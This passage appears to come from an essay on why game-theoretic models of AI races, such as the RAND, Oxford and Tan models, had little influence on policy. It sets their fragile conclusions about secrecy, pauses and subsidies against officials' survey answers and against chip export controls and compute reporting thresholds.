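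A less obvious consequence of the game is that a worse disaster never removes the outcome in which both countries race, though it does lower the amount of trust that restraint requires. When the rival accelerates, a country does 16 points better by accelerating too, at either value of c (50 against 34, or 40 against 24). The difference would still be 16 points if c were 1,000, because the country's loss from disaster is then the same whatever it does. A country in the coordination game should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 16/c, which is 80% when c is 20 but only 10% when c is 160.

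The RAND game can also run over many rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a given round, both countries collect an interim return on their progress. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma at c = 10 when each country is committed to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable when the careful pace earns at least 6 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10%, the careful pace needs to earn only about 0.7 points more.

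At c = 20, longer timelines can hurt cooperation instead of helping it. Suppose that accelerating alone earns 1 point more per round than the careful pace, perhaps because faster development brings in more revenue. Restraint is then stable if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round but unstable if the chance is 10%, because the fear of disaster outweighs the interim returns only when AGI is near. So the effect of long timelines depends on whether c is above or below 16, the same threshold that separates the two games. Even when a model's main result is intuitive, its implications for an official's next question can be fragile.

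### What rivals know about each other

The Oxford model's surprising result, that teams are safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, is about something governments partly control. They decide how much to publish, what to classify and how hard to spy. No government can choose complete ignorance, since it always knows something about its own programme. In practice it chooses between secrecy, the model's private information, and openness, the model's public information. The Oxford formulas give no consistent answer about which is safer. For two teams, the risk of disaster is:

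| Enmity | µ (how much capability matters) | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 15% | 30% |

Openness lowers the risk by 11 percentage points in the first row and doubles it in the last. An official deciding whether to publish would need to know both enmity and µ.

The Oxford model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a race in which luck matters. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

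e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Decisiveness, m, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time at m = 6 and more than 99% of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the Oxford model.

Emery-Xu et al. find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state has little reason to cut safety if doing so barely changes its chance of winning. They also find that openness is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In their worked example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer once decisiveness (m) passes about 6.

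Under openness, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the state behind sees that cutting corners will not help. The danger comes from states that learn they are close, since each can overtake the other with a small cut in safety. The gain from such a cut depends heavily on decisiveness (m). For two states that are exactly level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about 23 percentage points if m is 100, but by only 1.5 points if m is 6. Close rivals therefore quickly return to taking precautions as decisiveness falls.

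Under secrecy, the danger comes from weak states. A state that knows its own capability is low suspects that it is behind and takes risks, whatever its rival's actual position. It does not know the size of the gap, which is fairly wide on average, so a moderate increase in the role of luck does little to change its decision. As luck comes to matter more, risk therefore falls more slowly under secrecy than under openness, and at some point secrecy becomes the riskier of the two.

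Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm part of the original surprising result. A race in which no state knows any state's capability, including its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. But they describe complete ignorance as a lower bound on what states know, not as a realistic condition, so this finding gives governments little to act on.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with four historical cases. The first is a secret race in which a state that wrongly believed it was behind took risks. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up, but he did not show them the missiles. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the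 Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The second case, a close race in the open, is the space race, which the United States sped up after the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The third is the South African nuclear weapons programme, which was hidden from the 1970s until the government dismantled it in 1990 and 1991, and which provoked no race. The fourth is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an example of an open and wide gap, under which most states accept that they are far behind.

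The cases fit the theory, but the modellers chose them as illustrations, with only one for each combination of secrecy and gap, so they do not show how often real races follow the pattern. The missile build-up was also mainly a contest over numbers, not a race to finish a new and dangerous technology first.

Another change to the Oxford model raises the risk of disaster. In the original, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, because both sides often run many risky tests in real races. If overall safety is the average of the two states' precautions, each state gains less from its own care and relies more on the other's. In the most decisive version of the race, with µ and enmity both at 1 and no information about capabilities, each state's safety level falls from one half to one quarter, and the risk of disaster rises from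 50% to 75%.

### Whether a lead makes a race safer

In the Oxford model with public information, a wider lead always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds a more complicated pattern in when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

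A simplified calculation shows why hostility and capability both matter. Say that winning is worth 0 to the laggard, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity. If the laggard waits, it loses. If it deploys early, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. Deploying early is better when

w × e > d × (1 − e).

With a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the laggard gambles if enmity is above 0.4. If weaker technology lowers its chance of winning to 10%, it gambles only if enmity is above about 0.67.

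The result matters for policies meant to keep a rival behind, such as restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Holding back a rival that is far behind or not very hostile prevents a dangerous close race, but holding back one that is hostile and nearly level may keep it in the position where it is most tempted to gamble. An official could therefore get opposite advice from the same model, depending on a judgement about the rival that intelligence agencies might well dispute.

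*Safety Not Guaranteed* contains a second reversal, about safety research. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than expected and may do harm, because it encourages competitors to use them. Suppose a government considers a system too dangerous to deploy because it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers cut the chance to 15% and the government then deploys it, their work has raised the risk from zero to 15%. Economists call this risk compensation. Few people would guess this result from common sense about races, but a funder could act on it only by knowing which systems governments are currently refusing to use.

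### Opposite advice on a pause

The clearest example of fragile advice comes from two recent models of whether a country should stop racing if the possible disaster is bad enough.

Economists usually expect the prospect of a large loss to make investors wait. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails when everyone shares the loss. In the model, two countries are close to deploying AGI, which has a value V, costs I to deploy, and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both countries lose D, whichever one deploys it. When the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from D is the same for both, so each country prefers to deploy first whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is.

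For example, suppose deployment costs 10 and the technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 30 to the country that deploys first. If a disaster would cost each country 100, deploying first has an expected value of −6 and coming second has an expected value of −20. If a disaster would cost each country 1,000, the values are −186 and −200. Deploying first is 14 points better in both cases, although both countries would be better off if neither deployed.

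Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which countries deploy at an expected loss. In the example, the region runs from V = 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a bigger disaster widens it instead of deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first expects to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious.

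Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and that a limited disaster would not stop the race either. The paper recommends two ways of changing the payoffs. The first is for developers to post money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The sum would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to align deployment with society's interests. Tan accepts that this is impossible when the disaster is global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. The second is for the winner to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need 40% of it if D were 100 and about 49% if D were 1,000.

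*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint of May 2026, gives nearly the opposite advice. It argues that a country may find it in its own interest to pause the development of superintelligence. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. The conclusion therefore matches a position the institute already held, although the mathematics does not depend on that position.

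In this model, each country either races or pauses. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of disaster, and if it paused, there is none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is a loss of C. A country that races against a pausing rival is more likely to win, but not certain to. If the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and uncertainty about the technology is at the paper's lower level (0.1), the racing country wins about 82% of the time.

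C is how bad a country considers a disaster, relative to how good it considers a safe win. If the rival is pausing, racing raises the country's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5% but brings a 12.3% chance of disaster, so racing is better only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing lowers the country's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2% and the chance of disaster from 15% to 12.3%, so pausing is better if C is above about 8.9.

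Countries with moderate fears are therefore in a coordination game, while those with strong enough fears pause whatever their rival does. The thresholds depend on the other quantities in the model, as the paper's formulas show for evenly matched countries:

| Setting | Both countries race | Either outcome is stable | Both countries pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
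| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7), uncertainty 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

In an unequal race, there is also a case in which only one country pauses. If the leader's capability advantage is 0.2 and the other settings match the first row, the leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

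### The assumption that divides them

Tan explains the difference from the RAND model by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing whether to race, whereas the AGI race has already begun and a country has to take its rival's acceleration as given. The RAND game supports the comparison. When the rival accelerates, c cancels there too, which is why accelerating is 16 points better at any level of c. Tan's result is half of the RAND result, the half in which trust is zero. (Tan thanks Abraham and Moon for comments on the paper.)

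*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disagrees with Tan's model, finding that a country that fears disaster enough will pause even when its rival is racing. The two models differ in what one country's restraint achieves. In Tan's model, if one country holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster, so restraint saves nobody. In the first model, the pausing country still has an 18.2% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no disaster. Pausing therefore makes the world slightly safer, which is worth a large sacrifice if the disaster is bad enough.

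Changing this assumption inside the RAND game has the same effect. In Abraham and colleagues' version, both countries lose c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. If they instead lose c only when an accelerating country wins, a careful country facing an accelerating rival gives up 16 points of expected prize but avoids the loss 30% of the time. Once c exceeds about 53, a country does better by being careful whatever its rival does, and mutual acceleration is no longer stable.

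Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether a country that takes full precautions could realistically finish first, and on whether its safe AI would stop anyone else from building an unsafe one later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that the race ends when somebody wins, and lists this among its limitations. In its model, a country that pauses can still win the race, so its pause is more like a slower and very careful programme than a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence.

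Tan's result also depends on a fragile assumption, that the two countries' systems are equally likely to be safe. The size of the disaster, D, drops out only when the countries believe this. If a country believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%, a larger D makes it more willing to deploy first, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium. With D at 100 and a deployment cost of 10, it would deploy at any value of the technology. Conversely, with the same D and cost, a country that gives its own AI a 70% chance and its rival's 80% should wait until the technology is worth about 29, up from about 14 if it thought the two equally safe.

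### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma at all

People who oppose a pause often say that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so any agreement will collapse. The reply is that a high enough risk of catastrophe changes the game, and it needs very little mathematics. Give a country 0 if nobody builds superintelligence, a gain of w if it builds one safely before its rival, an equal loss if the rival does, and a loss of d if the technology causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability q. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)w − qd, which is negative when

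q > w / (w + d).

If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the risk has to be above 50% before a country prefers mutual restraint to building alone. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a coordination game, and a pause is stable as long as each side is confident that the other is keeping to it.

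The argument does not refute Tan. If the rival builds, the country faces the same risk q whether or not it builds too, so the risk cancels out, as in Tan's model, and the country should build. The two arguments differ over whether a country can reasonably hope that its rival will wait. With a 20% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will do the same. Tan's model leaves out this possibility because it starts from a race already under way. Other recent models allow more room for restraint, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can slow down or speed up at any moment.

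Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat, how likely it is, and how much each side knows about what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues put *A Prisoner's Dilemma* in their title, but their condition allows for either game.

### Whether a reversal can be useful

A modeller could reply that the reversals are the models' most valuable results, and that models which always gave the same answer would be useless. If the choice between openness and secrecy depends on how decisive the race is, an official has learned that decisiveness is worth investigating. If the case for a pause depends on whether a careful country could still win, that is a better question for an intelligence agency than whether AI is dangerous.

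The reply works only if officials can find out the fact on which the best policy depends. Decisiveness is hard to measure, as Emery-Xu and colleagues admit, and they suggest judging it from how certain researchers are about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and the scientists had stopped publishing. If that is a guide, decisiveness can change within a few years, and the best policy on openness may change with it. A government that had published its capabilities early, when that was safer, could not make them secret again.

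The harm assigned to a catastrophe is a different kind of quantity, because a government partly decides how much it fears one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the perceived harm has been rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. These are evidence of concern but do not show whether any government considers a catastrophe one, two or nine times as bad as victory is good, and the best strategy in the model depends on that ratio.

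The reply is strongest on the question of what a rival is doing, which governments can investigate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify one another's programmes, since in every version of their game a country accelerates if it expects its rival to. Tan agrees that monitoring chips and conducting independent audits would calm the early part of the race, but warns that a competitor that was behind and could see its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system at the last moment. Tan therefore wants verification combined with a shared prize. Nuclear arms control negotiators knew the value of verification long before anyone modelled an AI race, but Tan's warning about last-minute deployment adds to what they knew.

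The models also agree on more than the dispute over pauses suggests. A smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier in the RAND game, in Tan's model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and lower enmity makes the Oxford race and its successors safer. Advice to reduce what a country loses by coming second is therefore not fragile. But it is close to common sense, and the models give little guidance on how to follow it. In Tan's example, the winner would have to give away at least 40% of a hugely valuable technology.

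Only a few results are neither obvious nor easily reversed. One is that making a possible disaster more severe cannot by itself stop a race if holding back would save nobody. Most of these results also depend on a condition that is hard to check.

Timing is a serious problem for the claim that the models had little influence because their conclusions were fragile. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formulas already gave conflicting answers about openness in 2013, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* dates from 2022, the journal article by Emery-Xu and colleagues from 2023, and the papers with opposing conclusions about a pause from 2025 and 2026. Officials who ignored the race models in the 2010s could hardly have been put off by these later contradictions. The claim that the conclusions were obvious doesn't have this problem, because officials could have found them obvious at any time.

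## The view that officials wanted levers they could use

Governments act through instruments such as export licences, reporting rules, subsidies and treaties. Most race models explain why rivals cut corners but don't identify an instrument that would stop them. Officials may therefore have passed over the models and listened to researchers who pointed to something a government could regulate, the chips companies use to train AI. American officials have told survey researchers that formal models are of little use to them, and governments have written rules about chips. But nobody has shown that officials considered the race models and rejected them because they offered no usable instrument, so that part of the explanation is an inference.

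### What officials say they use

In the *2011 Policymaker Survey*, the political scientists Avey and Desch (2013) asked people who had held senior national security posts in the United States what they wanted from academics. They tried to reach 915 officials who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 completed the questionnaire. The respondents had spent an average of 24 years in government, and 59% described their main job as making policy.

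One question was how useful policymakers find different social science methods. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William and Mary, which had helped with the first survey, asked 625 officials the same question in the winter of 2017 to 2018. The table gives both sets of replies as percentages, with the later ones taken from TRIP (2018).

| Method | Very useful, 2011 | Not very or not at all useful, 2011 | Very useful, 2017–18 |
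|---|---|---|---|
| Area studies (research on particular regions) | 66 | 3 | 48 |
| Contemporary case studies | 60 | 3 | 53 |
| Historical case studies | 54 | 4 | 40 |
| Policy analysis | 53 | 6 | 64 |
| Quantitative analysis | 18 | 30 | 36 |
| Operations research | 16 | 36 | Not asked |
| Theoretical analysis | 5 | 45 | 7 |
| Formal models | 4 | 59 | 10 |

Formal models, the category that includes game theory, were the only method that more than half of the 2011 respondents rated as not very useful or not useful at all. In the later survey just over half still did, although experiments were rated slightly worse. The share who rated formal models "very useful" rose from 4% to 10%, but this may only be because TRIP had added officials who worked on trade and development.

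The higher an official's rank, the less likely he or she was to think formal models useful, according to a draft of Avey and Desch's article quoted on The Monkey Cage, a political science blog. Henry Farrell, who wrote the post, doubted that the mathematics was to blame. He thought scholars chose inward-looking topics, had little incentive to address the public and lacked places to publish short, timely work. Avey and Desch (2013), in *What do policymakers want from academics?*, agreed that sophisticated methods need not put readers off, but complained that scholars often used them for their own sake, with no clear idea of how the results would help anyone make policy.

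The 2017–18 replies partly support Farrell's view. When TRIP asked what stopped officials' colleagues from using academic work, 56% of respondents called lack of time a "very significant" obstacle, 45% said the same of work that was too abstract, and only 11% said it of work that was too quantitative. One respondent to the 2011 survey, asked for an example of useless research, wrote "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages". The Oxford report was only eight pages long, so its abstraction would have been more of an obstacle than its length.

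Officials can find strategic theory useful. When asked to name useful research, several of the 2011 respondents named Thomas Schelling, and one praised his and Howard Raiffa's work on game theory and systems analysis. Nearly all (99%) knew the theory of mutual assured destruction, which holds that two countries are less likely to fight if each can survive a nuclear attack and strike back. Of those who said whether it influenced their work, 56% said yes. Only 21% had heard of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's "expected utility" approach to foreign policy, which is closer to a formal model. The ideas that reached officials could be stated in a sentence and came through books, magazines, opinion pieces and colleagues.

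The surveys also give some evidence against the view that officials wanted levers. In 2011, 69% of those who related social science to their work said it gave them intellectual background, and only 13% said it applied directly. The later figures were 68% and 24%. If most officials use research as background, a race model could have been useful to them without recommending a particular rule. However, policy analysis did well in the surveys, which supports the view because such work compares options a government could choose.

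In another part of the later survey, TRIP told officials that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts had concluded that a policy would benefit the United States. The share of officials who said this would make them more likely to support the policy was 27%, 56% and 77% respectively. Race modellers disagree even about whether a pause can hold, so they could not have offered officials a majority large enough to be persuasive.

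The research governments request may be better evidence of what they want than what officials say. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* (2015) counted the skills requested in 75 research projects that the State Department had offered to universities. Descriptive, historical or qualitative work appeared in 84% of them, quantitative skills in 12% and formal models in none. The projects were for undergraduates, though, which may explain why they required few technical skills. The article also notes that Avey and Desch heard mostly from senior people in the Defense Department, whereas junior staff across the government often do the reading.

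The most recent survey included no questions about research methods and does not settle the matter. For the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) contacted 3,579 current and former officials between November 2022 and January 2023, and 291 (about 8%) replied. When asked for up to three main sources of information on international affairs, 20% of respondents named academic articles or books, 48% named internet news and 36% named their professional network.

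All three surveys covered only the American executive branch, and none included questions about AI. In each, officials described their own habits or those of their colleagues. Officials who answer academics' questionnaires probably think better of academics than those who don't, so the low rating of formal models is, if anything, likely to be too high. The officials were also rating formal models in general, and most had probably never seen a model of an AI race.

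### Why chips make a good lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI through its hardware. Some of its 19 authors already knew the theory of rivalry well. Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had written with Askell about AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma, and Robert Trager had modelled technology races. Several of the 19, including Sastry, the first author, worked at OpenAI, which rules on compute would affect.

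Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build an AI system. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models without taking them from their owner. A government that wants to keep an algorithm from spreading is trying to control information. A chip is a physical object, and while one company is using it, another cannot.

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute governable:

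- Inspectors can detect it. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips, in a large data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.
- Sellers can withhold it. A manufacturer can refuse to ship a chip, and a cloud company can refuse to rent one out.
- Officials can measure it. Chips have a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, and the number of operations in a training run can be reported and checked.
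- Few companies can supply it. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, so a regulator has only a few businesses to deal with.

Compute is a useful lever only if it substantially affects what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, compute is one of the most reliable signs of a system's potential impact. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since deep learning took off around 2010. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, put the increase for leading systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

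Governments could use these properties to see what developers are doing, influence who builds what, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues discuss ideas such as requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, keeping an international register of AI chips, limiting how many chips can be networked together, and blocking risky training runs unless several parties consent. They say some ideas were already being piloted while others still needed basic research, and they disagree about which would be desirable.

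They also list the weaknesses of regulating compute. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer chips, so any fixed limit goes out of date, and some dangerous systems may need little compute. Reports of who has how many chips would be a target for spies. Licences for large amounts of compute might protect the biggest companies from competition.

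### From chip research to rules

Researchers made parts of this argument several years before governments acted on it. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out, in 2018, how much compute mattered for governing AI. In 2020 Ben Buchanan described data, algorithms and compute as the "AI triad", and Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained how much more efficient specialised AI chips were than ordinary ones.

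On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. It also restricted the equipment and software China would need to make advanced chips itself. Officials called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of goods, and left out consumer products such as gaming chips. They revised the rules on 17 October 2023.

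One gap was that a Chinese company barred from buying the chips could still rent them from a cloud provider. In 2023 several researchers, including Heim, proposed that cloud companies be required to identify customers who used large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their clients. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, contained a provision of this kind for foreign customers. This is the closest match between a researchers' proposal and an official rule. The provision resembled the proposal and came after it, but there is no documented link between them, which the decision test requires. The October 2022 controls also resembled and followed earlier research without a documented link, though chip researchers who went to work in government may have contributed from the inside.

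The order also required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and to share the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. According to Sastry and colleagues, as of February 2024 no publicly known model had passed the general threshold and one appeared to have passed the biological one.

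The EU AI Act sets similar thresholds, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* notes. The version passed in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of such models have extra safety duties. If training compute doubles every six months, the largest models will go from the EU threshold to the American one in about 20 months.

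President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting rule. Later that year, California adopted the same figure of 10²⁶ in a law on frontier AI. The European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The export controls remained under the new president but became subject to bargaining. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a share of the revenue.

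Neither threshold came from a theory of how dangerous an AI system of a given size is. American officials set theirs above any system then known to exist, in order to cover future ones. This weakens the idea that officials rejected race models because the inputs were uncertain. They were willing to base a rule on a number loosely connected to danger, as long as a company could calculate it and an inspector could check it.

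### What each kind of advice asks of an official

The most hopeful advice from the Oxford model was to reduce enmity. An official following it could propose a joint laboratory, share some research or arrange regular meetings with the other side. Each would need the rival's agreement and perhaps years of work, and a new government on either side could undo it. The official would have no way to measure whether enmity had fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, or to know whether the meetings were the cause.

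Requiring a licence for a chip is much simpler. The official needs a list of technical limits, a law that already allows the government to control exports, and staff to approve or refuse applications. The rule binds companies within the country's reach, so the rival does not have to agree to it. The following month, the official can tell a minister how many licences were refused. Enforcement is difficult because people smuggle chips and consumer chips keep getting faster, and Sastry and colleagues record serious doubts about how well the American controls were targeted and enforced. But these are ordinary export control problems, and governments have offices to deal with them.

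Race modellers did propose levers, such as the sanctions that Han and colleagues studied, the windfall clause and Tan's bond. But no existing office had the power to carry out these proposals, and there was no unit in which to measure the results. Tan's bond, for instance, needs somebody to issue safety certificates, and nobody yet knows how to certify that a very advanced system is safe.

The two kinds of advice also serve different aims. The modellers mostly asked how to keep a race from ending in disaster for everyone. According to Sastry and colleagues, the chip controls were meant to slow the technological advance of geopolitical adversaries, especially in military capabilities. In a race model, that amounts to trying to win. An official with this aim would have had little use for advice on lowering enmity, however practical it was. This difference in aims may explain more of the models'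 lack of influence than the absence of a usable lever does.

The explanation also covers only part of the period. Chips became a prominent subject of AI policy around 2020 to 2022, so the appeal of regulating them cannot explain officials' lack of interest in the Oxford model in the years just after 2013.

### Putting the lever into a race model

Researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a race model around something a government or a cloud company can change, the price of compute. Two or more developers each buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. The amount of compute a developer puts into performance, Xₚ, produces a performance level

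p = B × Xₚ^β,

and the amount it puts into safety, Xₛ, produces a safety level

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The last term matters most. When θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and the larger θ is, the more safety a developer loses by improving performance. Jensen and colleagues connect θ with what other researchers call the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

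A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety level s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. In the main version, even developers that lose the race can cause a disaster. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone loses d if there is one. Each developer pays for the compute it uses.

The main result concerns identical developers who face the same price. Dearer compute makes the race safer if, and only if,

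θ > α/β.

If a higher price makes each developer buy half as much compute, and the split between safety and performance stays the same, safety work shrinks, but the systems are also less capable and so easier to control. Halving both amounts multiplies s by 2^(θβ − α), so s rises exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

If two developers have α and β both equal to 0.5, and each has an 80% chance of causing no disaster, their joint chance of a safe outcome is 64%. If θ is 2, halving their compute raises each developer's chance to 85% and the joint chance to 72%. If θ is 0.5, halving their compute lowers each developer's chance to 77% and the joint chance to 59%. At θ = 1 the price makes no difference. The developers would also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when they solve for the equilibrium by computer.

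The model also allows a subsidy that lowers the price of compute for only one developer. Making that developer's compute extremely cheap can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its compute on safety instead of performance. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that also values better performance for its own sake may keep pursuing it even without competition.

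When two developers are identical, a small subsidy to one makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and a small increase in one's price makes it safer. This is the same condition as before, because a small change in one developer's price shifts overall safety by half as much as the same change for both. Jensen and colleagues write about subsidies, not export controls, but a control that makes chips more expensive for one of two evenly matched rivals is a price increase of this kind. The model therefore gives one condition under which a modest control would reduce the risk and another under which it would increase it.

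It is even less obvious who should get a subsidy. Suppose one developer is twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and the subsidy halves the price of compute for whoever receives it. In the examples that Jensen and colleagues plot, subsidising only the more productive developer is best when θ is fairly high, because its larger lead leaves it freer to be careful. When θ is higher still, subsidising nobody is best.

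The intuitive policy of helping the more careful developer works reliably in the model if one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than the other does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only somewhat, helping the careful one often makes things worse. If being careful instead means fearing a disaster more, subsidising the less fearful developer is better under many settings, because it would cut many corners to catch up if it fell behind, whereas the more fearful one would not.

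The paper answers the complaint that race models have no levers, since a government can observe and change the price of compute. But its conclusion depends on θ, which describes how much harder safety becomes as systems improve, and nobody has measured θ for the systems officials worry about. Jensen and colleagues cite good evidence that performance rises with compute in the way they assume, but say that far less research exists on safety. They could not prove their results in general, so they checked them by computer for many combinations of values. The paper is dated February 2023, four months after the United States imposed its controls, so it could not have informed them.

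### Whether a lever without a theory speeds up the race

Chips gave officials something they could easily regulate, but that does not show that regulating them makes anyone safer. Critics of the October 2022 controls say they may have sped up China's own chipmaking, because a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make them. Sastry and colleagues note that China responded by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking, that it reportedly stockpiled equipment before further controls took effect, and that Chinese manufacturing had advanced enough to produce a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones. Some observers thought the United States had acted too early and should have kept China dependent on foreign chips, which it could still have cut off later.

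In the Oxford model with public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, ∆/e. Export controls are meant to increase the lead, but they may also make the target country more hostile, so they reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, which gives a safety level of 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.8, safety is still 0.5. If enmity rises to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.4. An official who looks only at chip shipments would see the effect on the lead and miss the effect on enmity.

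Defenders of the controls answer that China was working towards making its own advanced chips long before October 2022, so its later progress is not evidence that the controls caused it. That is a fair point, but China may still have tried harder since then. Settling the question would require knowing how quickly Chinese chipmaking would have advanced without the controls, and the advances that Sastry and colleagues describe are consistent with either view.

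A further reply is that chips can serve cooperation as well as rivalry. Abraham and colleagues concluded that countries need ways to verify one another's programmes, and chips are the part of an AI programme that outsiders can most easily count. Sastry and colleagues' examples include an international chip register and a joint AI project between countries, and the joint project is close to what Armstrong and colleagues recommended in 2013. Sastry and colleagues also advise governments to review periodically which technologies they control. Governments can reverse a licence rule more easily than a treaty, but a country that built its own chip factories while the rule was in force will probably keep them.

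## The view that the researchers moved to applied work

New rules about chips and AI safety created work for people who could write, check and improve them. According to this explanation, the race modellers were among those who took up such work. A model seldom reaches officials unless somebody explains it, answers questions about it and adapts it when circumstances change. If the few people able to do that for the race models left for AI companies, governments and policy institutes, the models lost their advocates. Several of these moves are documented, and one modeller has publicly explained his, but the claim that the moves kept the models from having influence is an inference.

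### How funders and organisers saw the field

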